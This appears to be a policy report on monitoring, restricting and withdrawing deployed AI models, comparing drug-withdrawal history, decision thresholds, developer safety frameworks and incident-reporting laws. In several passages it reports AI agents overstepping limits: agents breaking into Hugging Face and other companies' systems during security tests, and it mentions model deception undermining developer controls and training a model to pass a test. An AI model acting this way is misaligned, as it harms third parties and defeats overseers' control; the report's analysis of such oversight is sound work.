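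Another change, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. These failures affected quality, not safety, but a dangerous fault could escape notice in the same way. To reproduce a failure, investigators need the exact model, instructions, settings, software and hardware that the user had.

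### Harm that builds up over months

Replay compares individual answers, so it can miss a harm that develops slowly, such as dependence on a companion chatbot. Rerunning a saved conversation on an older version would show slightly different replies. It would not show whether the user would have called a friend instead, because months of use had already affected the user when they wrote those messages.

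Rapid vaccine monitoring has the same weakness. Gandhi and colleagues explain that it works much better for reactions that appear soon after an injection than for harms such as cancer, which may take months or years to appear. To study slow harms, a developer could randomly keep some users on a suspect version for six months, but this would raise serious ethical objections. A better experiment would randomly offer some existing users a feature that might protect them, such as reminders to take a break, and then survey both groups for months. The developer would compare everyone offered the feature with everyone else, since users who accept it may differ from those who refuse. If the offer reduced loneliness, this would be evidence that heavy use contributes to loneliness, but it would not prove that a particular version does.

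### From alert to confirmed signal

The checks should start with the cheapest and end with those that need new data. *Active Vaccine Safety Surveillance* describes a procedure from Sentinel's pilot stage in which investigators prepared a plan for the product, then reviewed the data and the program code, and only afterwards ran further analyses with different designs. A similar order would work for a hosted model:

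1. Write down the suspected harm, the versions involved, the comparison and the result that would count as confirmation.
2. Read the reports, merge duplicates and correct the dates and version numbers. Check that a change in the form or the classifier did not create the rise.
3. Divide by use, apply a threshold that allows for repeated checks, and look for publicity or a similar rise in unrelated complaints.
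4. Compare similar users and similar products, so that a difference in who uses the model does not pass for a difference in safety.
5. Try to reproduce the failure with the exact configuration, and replay prompts on the old and new versions. For a slow harm, begin following users instead.
6. Look for support in evidence that does not depend on the original reports, such as a random sample of conversations, records from a hospital or an ethical experiment.
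7. Record the signal as confirmed, refuted or unresolved, with the reasons. Give an unresolved signal a date for another review.

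## Setting the threshold for restricting or withdrawing a model

A developer may have to decide whether to act on a signal of harm before anyone has confirmed it. Waiting prolongs the harm if the signal is true, but acting on a false signal deprives people of a useful model. Drug regulators and manufacturers have faced the same choice for decades, usually with weak evidence.

### What it has taken to withdraw a drug

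*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers prescription medicines withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. Liver damage was the most common reason (18%), and deaths contributed to a quarter of the withdrawals. For 71% of the drugs, the best evidence available before the year a country first withdrew them was case reports on individual patients. Randomised trials or systematic reviews supported only 7% of the withdrawals.

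The evidence behind drug withdrawals has improved. Case reports were the best evidence for 85% of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s, 64% of those from the 1990s and 35% of those from 2000 to 2008, although the last group contains only 26 drugs.

The median time from the first reported reaction to a drug to its first withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. The first report came sooner after launch for newer drugs, but earlier reports did not lead to faster action afterwards. An AI developer could similarly build excellent monitoring and still take just as long to decide how to respond to its findings.

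These delays look long partly because the researchers counted from the earliest report they could find, and a single case may not have justified action when it appeared. They also studied only withdrawn drugs, so their figures don't measure how often regulators were right to leave a suspected drug on sale. Even so, the long wait seldom produced good evidence, and in most cases regulators or manufacturers still had little more than case reports when they withdrew the drug.

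Countries also disagreed about the same drugs. Only 9.3% of the 462 were withdrawn worldwide, and 39% were withdrawn in just one country. The diabetes drug troglitazone was withdrawn in Britain over deaths from liver damage, while the United States at first only changed the label to require more liver tests. Some disagreement is reasonable, because a drug may be riskier in one population or have no affordable substitute in a poor country. But *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) points out that there are no well-established criteria for when to withdraw a drug.

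That earlier study covered 95 drugs for which death was a stated reason for withdrawal. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, but 47% were not withdrawn anywhere for more than two years. The researchers concluded that some deaths were avoidable, and recommended that regulators consider suspending a drug early while they investigate.

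Acting on weak evidence sometimes turned out to be right. Asthma deaths fell markedly in New Zealand after the asthma drug fenoterol left the market. In other cases, the link between the drug and the deaths remained unclear, and experts still dispute the withdrawals.

### Vioxx, and two drugs that came back

Decisions can be slow even when the evidence is good. Merck launched the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999 as gentler on the stomach than older drugs. In a trial of about 8,000 patients, published in November 2000, those taking rofecoxib had about four times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group.

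The FDA added the heart findings to the label in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug only in September 2004, after a trial testing whether it prevented bowel polyps found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it as among those taking a placebo. A team led by Peter Jüni later pooled the earlier trials and concluded that the danger was clear by the end of 2000.

For almost four years, the debate was about whether rofecoxib or naproxen explained the difference. That question mattered much less for a temporary restriction than for a permanent withdrawal, because most patients could have taken another painkiller, and those with heart disease faced the greatest risk if Merck was wrong.

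Natalizumab (Tysabri), a multiple sclerosis drug, shows how a quick suspension can work. Its makers suspended sales in February 2005, three months after approval, when two trial patients developed PML, a rare and often fatal brain infection. The screening rule for drug signals requires at least three reports, so it would not have flagged these two. But PML is so rare in people with multiple sclerosis that two cases were alarming. Investigators then re-examined about 3,000 trial patients, confirmed a third case and put the risk at roughly one in 1,000.

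Many patients with few other options were willing to accept that risk. In June 2006 the FDA allowed the drug back on condition that doctors, infusion centres and patients enrolled in a programme that checks for symptoms before each dose. Alosetron, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, also returned under restrictions. Its maker withdrew it in 2000 after severe and sometimes fatal bowel complications, and it returned in 2002 for women with severe symptoms that other treatments had not relieved.

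A withdrawn drug's return to the market is not always justified by new evidence. Sweden readmitted the painkiller metamizole in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999. Two slimming drugs returned to the European market because of legal action, without any new findings on their safety or benefits (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016, *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*).

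AI developers can complete this cycle much faster. OpenAI has described monitoring a model during internal use and finding unwanted behavior that its tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on this behavior, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access. But the model had few users, and a pause is harder once millions of people depend on a model.

### Overdose, abuse and the misuse of AI

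Drugs that killed people at normal doses left the market an average of four years after the first reported death, compared with 13 years when the deaths came from overdoses. The median time from first report to withdrawal also differed among the slimming drugs. It was half a year for those that damaged the heart and seven years for those that people abused or became dependent on.

These groups are small. The overdose figure covers only 12 drugs, so one or two very long delays could have raised the average considerably. Neither study tested why the delays were longer. Regulators may have blamed the users, hoped that tighter prescribing would be enough, or hesitated to take a drug away from patients who used it properly.

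Blame is a poor reason for AI developers to act more slowly on misuse, though they could easily reason the same way. When a criminal uses a model to write fraudulent emails, the criminal is clearly to blame, and the model is working as designed for everyone else. But the victim of the fraud may never have used the model, whereas someone who takes an overdose is usually the person harmed. The victim's loss is also the same whether a criminal's request or a fault in the model caused it.

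Closing a criminal's account barely affects honest users, so it can be the best response. If criminals open new accounts, the developer will have to consider measures that affect everyone.

### A graded threshold

A simple calculation shows how much evidence each response needs. Suppose that a true signal means 100 units of harm a week, and let p be the probability that the signal is true. A restriction costs users 4 units a week in lost benefits and removes 70% of the harm. A withdrawal costs 20 units a week and removes all of it, as it can for a hosted model but not for published weights. The expected weekly costs are:

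- Doing nothing: 100p
- Restriction: 4 + 30p
- Withdrawal: 20

Restriction is better than doing nothing when 4 + 30p is less than 100p, which happens when p is above 4/70, or 5.7%. Withdrawal is better than restriction when 20 is less than 4 + 30p, which happens when p is above 16/30, or 53%. Between those two probabilities, the developer should restrict the model and keep investigating.

A developer that can't restrict a model should withdraw it once p passes 20%, because the expected loss from doing nothing is then more than 20 units a week. A workable restriction therefore lets the developer act earlier and keep the model available for longer. But if restricting the model means a loss of 4 units, it would never be the best choice unless it removed at least a fifth of the harm.

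The developer can update p as evidence arrives. Suppose one in ten alerts of this kind turns out to be true, so p starts at 10%, which already justifies a restriction. The developer then runs a test that comes out positive for 80% of true alerts and 10% of false ones. A positive result raises p to 47%, so the restriction stays. A second positive result, from an independent test of the same quality, raises p to 88%, and the developer should withdraw the model. If the first test had been negative, p would have fallen to 2.4% and the developer could have lifted the restriction.

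Replaying the same prompts twice would not count as two tests, because the second replay would mostly repeat the first result.

### Severity, slow investigations and harmful replacements

Let H be the weekly harm if the signal is true. With the same costs and the same 70% restriction, the developer should restrict the model when p is above 4/(0.7H) and withdraw it when p is above 16/(0.3H).

| Weekly harm if the signal is true | Restrict above | Withdraw above |
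|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 57% | Never |
| 50 units | 11% | Never |
| 100 units | 5.7% | 53% |
| 500 units | 1.1% | 11% |
| 1,000 units | 0.6% | 5.3% |

"Never" means that restriction is better than withdrawal even when the harm is certain. A very severe harm, however, can justify withdrawal even when the signal is probably false. This partly justifies regulators' decisions to withdraw drugs based on case reports, since a few reports may be enough when patients are dying, but it doesn't justify the years they waited before acting.

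A longer investigation increases the total loss from a wrong choice. At a probability of 30%, the expected loss is 30 units a week from doing nothing and 13 from restriction. The difference adds up to 68 units over a four-week investigation and 442 over six months. However, if every loss builds up week by week, the length of the investigation doesn't change the thresholds.

The thresholds change if withdrawal also causes a one-off loss, such as the work customers must do to move to another model. If this loss is 60 units and the investigation will take four weeks, withdrawing the model is never better than restricting it. Withdrawal becomes better above 70% for a 12-week investigation, and above 57% for one lasting a year. So a developer that expects a slow investigation should be more willing to withdraw the model while it investigates. Companies tend to do the opposite and treat an unfinished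 investigation as a reason to change nothing.

Withdrawal can also push users towards something worse. If former users switch to a model with weaker safeguards and the switch causes 5 units of harm a week, the threshold for withdrawal rises from 53% to 70%. If it causes more than 14 units, restriction is better even when the developer is certain that the original signal is real. Some people who would switch after a withdrawal might keep using a restricted model, which is another reason to try restriction first. The developer should check where users go, because any company that wants to keep selling its product has an incentive to claim that they will switch to something worse.

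The same method works for misuse. Suppose that closing suspicious accounts costs 1 unit a week and removes 70% of the harm. Closing them is then worthwhile above a probability of 1.4%, and withdrawing the model is better only above 63%. If criminals return so easily that closing accounts removes only 20% of the harm, the threshold for withdrawal falls to 24%.

All these inputs are rough estimates, and any attempt to measure a suicide and an hour of lost work on a single scale is controversial. The calculation is still useful when it gives the same answer over a wide range of values. In the original example, a restriction is right for any p between 15% and 40%, so a developer who thinks p is in that range should not delay the restriction to settle the exact figure.

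### What developers have promised about released models

Developers' safety frameworks mostly address whether to release a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 of them and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment plans. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic made the clearest promise to withdraw a model already in use. If a model needed stronger safeguards and neither those nor temporary measures could control the risk, the company would "de-deploy" it and replace it with a less capable one until the safeguards were ready.

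Anthropic removed that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) contains no condition under which the company must withdraw a released model. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of all its public models, which must explain whether their benefits justify those risks. A report could lead to a withdrawal, but the policy does not specify what finding would require one. Anthropic also says that it would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer. It notes that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026), but this is not a commitment that outsiders can hold it to.

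The table compares these two versions with OpenAI's frameworks and the passages METR quoted from other developers in December 2025. Some of those developers may have revised their frameworks since then.

| Developer | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Required safeguards once a model reached a danger threshold | Replace the model if no adequate safeguard was possible |
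| Anthropic, July 2026 | Delay a release in certain situations that depend on competitors | Regular risk reports; no fixed condition for withdrawal |
| OpenAI | No deployment of a "High" risk model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | Monitoring may show that the model needs more safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | A governance body must accept the safety case | Monitoring may lead to a revised safety case and another review |
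| Meta | "Do not release" at high risk; stop development at critical risk | The release rule does not cover it |
| Microsoft | Pause deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk | The same rule could apply, but the wording is unclear |
| Amazon | No deployment above a danger threshold without adequate safeguards | Test again before a major update that could add capabilities |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* states that the company does not deploy models at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. Whether this rule applies after launch depends on what "deploy" means, which OpenAI could clarify in one sentence. If it means launching a model, the rule has no effect after launch day, but if it means keeping a model in service, the company would have to withdraw a model as soon as its safeguards proved inadequate.

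OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, that it records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may stop holding. This record would be a good place to commit to a response to each condition. For example, if the justification assumes that a classifier blocks 95% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could write that it will restrict the model within a day if the rate falls below 90%.

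In 2026, developers whose models reached the danger thresholds they had set strengthened safeguards or delayed new models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes stronger safeguards for the release of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Holding back a future model is an important precaution, but it does not reduce harm from models already in use.

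### Fixed triggers and judgment

A fixed trigger commits a developer to a response before it knows the drawbacks of that response. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the first such policies in 2023, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A company that could not safely train a more capable model without certain protections would have a strong reason to build them in time.

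Outsiders can also tell when a company breaks a precise rule. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished tests three days after its own three-month deadline. Nobody could have detected such a lapse if the company had only promised to test "regularly". Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. It may well have been right, but a rule constrains a company only weakly if the company can relax it after missing it.

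The 2026 rewrite was a much larger change of this kind. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now disregard any laboratory's promises.

Competition has weakened other rules too. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. This is the marginal-risk argument, which lowers H in the calculation above. If H is 10 units instead of 100, withdrawal is never the best choice. But if every company reasons this way, all the models stay available and the harm remains.

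Triggers are also hard to define for dangers that nobody has measured before. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI research that doubles the pace of AI progress. The company clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold was difficult to put into practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November the company told investors it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published an assessment concluding, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, but under a rule to withdraw any model that meets the threshold, people could have disagreed about what the company had to do.

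OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, now that models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Numerical limits are easier to apply. In the framework METR examined, xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The company could repeat that test every week on a released model. But a model could pass and still cause harm that the test does not cover, and a company could train a model to pass.

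The graded threshold is a reason to use triggers for restrictions and judgment for withdrawals. A restriction is reversible, causes little disruption and is worthwhile even when the signal is probably false, so a simple rule can trigger it even if the rule sometimes does so unnecessarily. For instance, a developer could commit to restricting a model within 24 hours whenever a sequential test crosses its threshold for a severe harm and staff have reproduced the failure. Withdrawal is more disruptive, and the decision depends on details that can't be written into a rule in advance, such as what users will switch to, so people should make it by a deadline. Staff should also be able to restrict a model when no trigger applies, because natalizumab's makers would have lost valuable time if they had waited for a third case.

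### Who should decide

The person who decides should have little to gain from leaving the model on sale. The OpenAI framework that METR examined gives the final decision to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the assessment if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks.

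Commercial interest can distort this decision even when everyone involved is honest. Suppose a company bears all the losses from restricting or withdrawing its model, including lost sales and angry customers, but only a tenth of the harm the model does, because most of it falls on strangers. In the company's own calculation, H is then 10 instead of 100, so it will restrict the model only when it is at least 57% sure of the harm, instead of 5.7%, and will never withdraw it. Fines and lawsuits can narrow this gap by making the company bear more of the harm.

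Drug makers have had similar incentives. Onakpoya and colleagues note in their study of deaths that Merck's statement on withdrawing rofecoxib referred to unpublished trial data and did not mention deaths. When European regulators acted against the antidepressant nefazodone because it damaged the liver, its manufacturer said it was withdrawing the drug for commercial reasons. Onakpoya and colleagues also report that American experts disagree about the remedy. Some want an independent group to assess the evidence on drugs already on sale, while others prefer to strengthen the FDA's own monitoring.

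Independent reviewers of an AI model would also have the problem that the developer holds most of the evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and says that Anthropic has begun to do this. He acknowledges that commercial competition can push companies to lower their standards, but argues that a company with good practices can also lead others to raise theirs. Evaluators with this access could see a signal as early as staff do, but they would still need some authority over the decision to stop a model.

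A developer could divide that authority according to how disruptive each response is. The head of safety, whose pay should not depend on sales, could restrict a model immediately and without approval. The chief executive could lift the restriction only with the agreement of a small panel drawn mostly from outside the company. The panel would have a fixed period, perhaps 14 days for a severe harm, to decide whether to withdraw the model, and would publish its estimate of p, its reasons and any dissent. If it missed the deadline, the restriction would stay in force, so nobody could keep a suspected model fully available by delaying the decision.

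## Who must report harm and who can order a withdrawal

A company can abandon its own safety rules, as Anthropic did with its promise to withdraw dangerous models. Governments can make some of these rules compulsory by requiring developers to report harm and giving an authority the power to stop a model. So far, AI laws do more to require reports than to provide for withdrawals.

### Drugs, devices and cars

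An American drug maker that learns of a serious side effect missing from the drug's label must report it to the FDA within 15 calendar days. Makers of medical devices have 30 days to report a death or serious injury, but only five working days if the danger calls for urgent action. A carmaker must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of concluding that a safety defect exists, so a company that is slow to reach that conclusion also reports late. General Motors took about a decade to act on faulty ignition switches, and in 2014 it paid a $35 million penalty for its late report.

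NHTSA can order a carmaker to recall vehicles. The FDA can order a device maker to stop distributing a device and to warn users, and can order a recall after giving the company a hearing. But the FDA has no general power to order drug recalls. The exceptions include vaccines and other biological products and, since 2018, controlled substances such as opioids.

Most drug recalls are formally voluntary, but a company that refuses one takes a large risk. The FDA can publicise the danger, ask a court to seize stock or stop sales, or begin withdrawing the drug's approval. Continuing to sell after a warning also makes later lawsuits harder to defend. In June 2017 the FDA asked Endo to stop selling Opana ER, an opioid painkiller that people were crushing and injecting, and Endo agreed the next month.

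A company that resists can keep its product on sale much longer. In October 2020, FDA staff proposed withdrawing approval of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after a large trial found no benefit. The manufacturer contested the proposal, and the approval lasted until April 2023. The US health secretary can suspend an approval immediately if a drug poses an imminent hazard, but this is extremely rare. It happened with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977.

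### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning the products or services people use, and for the general-purpose models inside them. Its strictest rules for lawful systems cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring, policing and medical devices. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

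The European Commission's text of *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of the provider or the organisation using the system becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

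The provider must also investigate, but it must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in any way that could affect later analysis of the cause. A developer that keeps an exact copy of the faulty version can roll back at once without destroying evidence.

Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the provider does not act, the European Commission's text of *Article 79* lets a national authority order it to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the provider still does not comply, the authority can itself ban or recall the system. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. An authority can also demand action against a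 high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 82 Compliant AI Systems Which Present a Risk*.

Few of these duties have practical effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their providers' duties, including Article 20. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

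The amendment did not postpone Articles 72, 73 and 79, which have applied since 2 August 2026, and this has caused confusion about when incident reporting starts. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay covers only the chapter on high-risk systems. Digital Policy Alert lists monitoring and incident reporting as applicable since August 2026 for AI in some regulated products. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reports too. The bank is probably right about the practical effect, because no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, so nobody has a high-risk incident to report before then.

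Many older systems will remain exempt after those dates, because the rules cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with an optional template for providers.

Authorities can already act against AI practices that the Act bans outright. Since 2 December 2026, the banned practices have included supplying systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems meant for other purposes if they foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards.

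The July amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This would include a developer's own chatbot. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to preserve data, and withdraw or recall a system. If a company defies an order, the AI Office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, that is up to €5 million a day.

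### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate others. Providers of these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026.

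The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines, in days, for reporting harm without "undue delay". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers have 10 days to report a death and 15 for other serious harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, they must then send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show another way that it complies with the Act.

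Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This power is stronger than the word suggests, because a provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first negotiate with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. But Article 93 sets no deadline for a withdrawal and requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". This gives the Commission wide discretion and leaves companies ample room to challenge a request in court.

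Free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, but Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows no exemption from incident reporting for those with systemic risk. The more important gap is that developers of smaller models, open or closed, have no duty under these rules to report incidents, even if a model proves dangerous, unless the Commission designates it as having systemic risk.

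### The United States and China

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives nobody the power to withdraw a model.

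SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model counts if it undermines the developer's controls and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The break-ins by Anthropic's models during security tests would probably not have qualified, even though they affected outside companies.

New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services from 1 January 2027. The Act relies on penalties and gives no one the power to order a withdrawal.

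Congress has passed no general AI law. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues explain that overriding these laws generally takes an act of Congress. NIST recommends that deployment "cease in a safe manner" when a system's risks are unacceptable (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*), but its framework is voluntary. The government can still act forcefully without a general law. In June 2026, it issued a directive that led Anthropic to take two models offline for everyone.

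China's Interim Measures of 2023 apply to generative AI services for the public. A provider that finds illegal content must promptly remove it, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report to the authorities. The authorities can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. Non-binding emergency guidelines issued in September 2025 define four levels of severity and cover events such as AI-generated cyberattacks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly address harmful content and security, and recommend requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks too.

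| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Power to stop supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs | Serious side effect missing from the label | 15 days | FDA | Can request a recall, go to court or withdraw approval |
| US medical devices | Death, serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent | FDA | Can order a recall |
| US vehicles | The maker concludes that a safety defect exists | 5 working days | NHTSA | Can order a recall |
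| EU high-risk AI systems (in practice from December 2027 or August 2028) | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most urgent cases | National authority or AI Office | Can order withdrawal or recall |
| EU models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Commission can request withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority if urgent | None |
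| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | None |
| US federal government | No general duty | None | None | No general AI law; directives in particular cases |
| China's Interim Measures | Illegal content or misuse | Promptly | Relevant authorities | Can suspend a service |

### Orders that cannot reach every copy

All these powers work best against a company that controls its model. If a government orders the withdrawal of published weights, the developer must stop distributing them. Depending on the law, the order may also bind websites that host the files and cloud companies that run them, but it does not bind someone in another country who already has a copy.

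The law also requires less of a developer that cannot reach the copies of its model. Under the EU's new ban on sexual images, a provider must take corrective measures when people get around its safeguards, but only measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the July amendment gives open-source release as an example. This is fair in that a developer cannot correct copies it cannot reach, but it means that publishing the weights can reduce a developer's later duties.

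A modified model may have no one responsible for it. European Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Removing safeguards uses far less, so the person who does it usually takes on none of a model provider's duties.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that a ban would still be worthwhile. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach these companies. A ban would make a dangerous model unattractive to ordinary businesses, and cooperation with China could deal with some copies abroad. The argument is good for models that need a data centre but weaker for small models and for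 attackers already willing to break the law.

Stopping a dangerous model before publication avoids the problem, but the US government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy, who calls the programme secretive, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a security test. In August 2026 Meta was planning to publish the weights of the model's successor, which could then escape the review although Meta would be unable to withdraw it.

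Supporters of the exclusion argue that reviewing safeguards is pointless if users can remove them. But a review can test what the model does without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. MacCarthy replies instead that users can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them. This reply is weaker because the operator of a hosted model can refuse or stop a fine-tuning job.

### Courts as a substitute for a regulator

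Where no agency can order a withdrawal, a government or private group can ask a court to stop a company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity.

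Under California's main unfair competition law, private plaintiffs such as the nonprofits must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. This is hard to show for a catastrophe that has not happened. The state does not face this difficulty, and its case concerns an attack that has already taken place. Even if the nonprofits win, an order against further development would not necessarily withdraw any model now in use.

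Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents, which may reveal what it knew and when. A judge can issue a temporary order within days if the evidence is strong. More often, litigation takes years and ends in payments for past harm. In 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over Vioxx, a drug it had withdrawn three years earlier. The prospect of such payments may make companies more careful, but courts are poorly placed to monitor a model every week. A court order also generally binds only the parties and people acting with them, so, like a regulator's order, it usually doesn't reach strangers who have copies of the model.

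### When the developer is bankrupt

The Japanese company Takata made airbag inflators that could explode and spray metal fragments at people in the car. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2017, with tens of millions of inflators still under recall in the United States. A competitor bought most of its business apart from those inflators for about $1.6 billion. The recall continued because US law makes carmakers responsible for repairing the vehicles they sell, even if a supplier made the faulty part.

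In the US, a carmaker that files for bankruptcy to reorganise must still carry out its recalls, and the law treats the cost as a government claim with priority over many other debts. AI law has no close equivalent. The EU AI Act requires member states to keep a bankrupt provider's technical documents available to the authorities, but this rule covers only high-risk systems and will not apply until 2027 or 2028. It also provides no money to investigate incidents or fix the system.

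The companion chatbot company Character.AI announced bankruptcy in October 2026 while facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reported. A buyer won the platform at auction in early December for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI's *Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the service will keep running and that user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. State attorneys general had earlier objected to the transfer of users' conversations, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

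A hosted model can stay in use after the company running it goes bankrupt. A bankruptcy court mainly tries to get a good price for creditors and has no particular expertise in whether a chatbot is safe. A buyer can often acquire the assets free of claims against the old company, so injured users have to seek compensation from whatever money the old company has left. The buyer should at least have to take over the incident reports, the saved model versions and any unfinished investigations.

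If a developer goes out of business after publishing a model's weights, there may be no buyer for the company and nobody to warn users or publish a fix. A government could require developers to set money aside before release, as US nuclear plant operators must do to pay for dismantling their reactors. The businesses that run the model could also take on some of the work, as carmakers did in the recalls of Takata's airbags. But few people who download weights have customers, staff or money comparable to a carmaker's.

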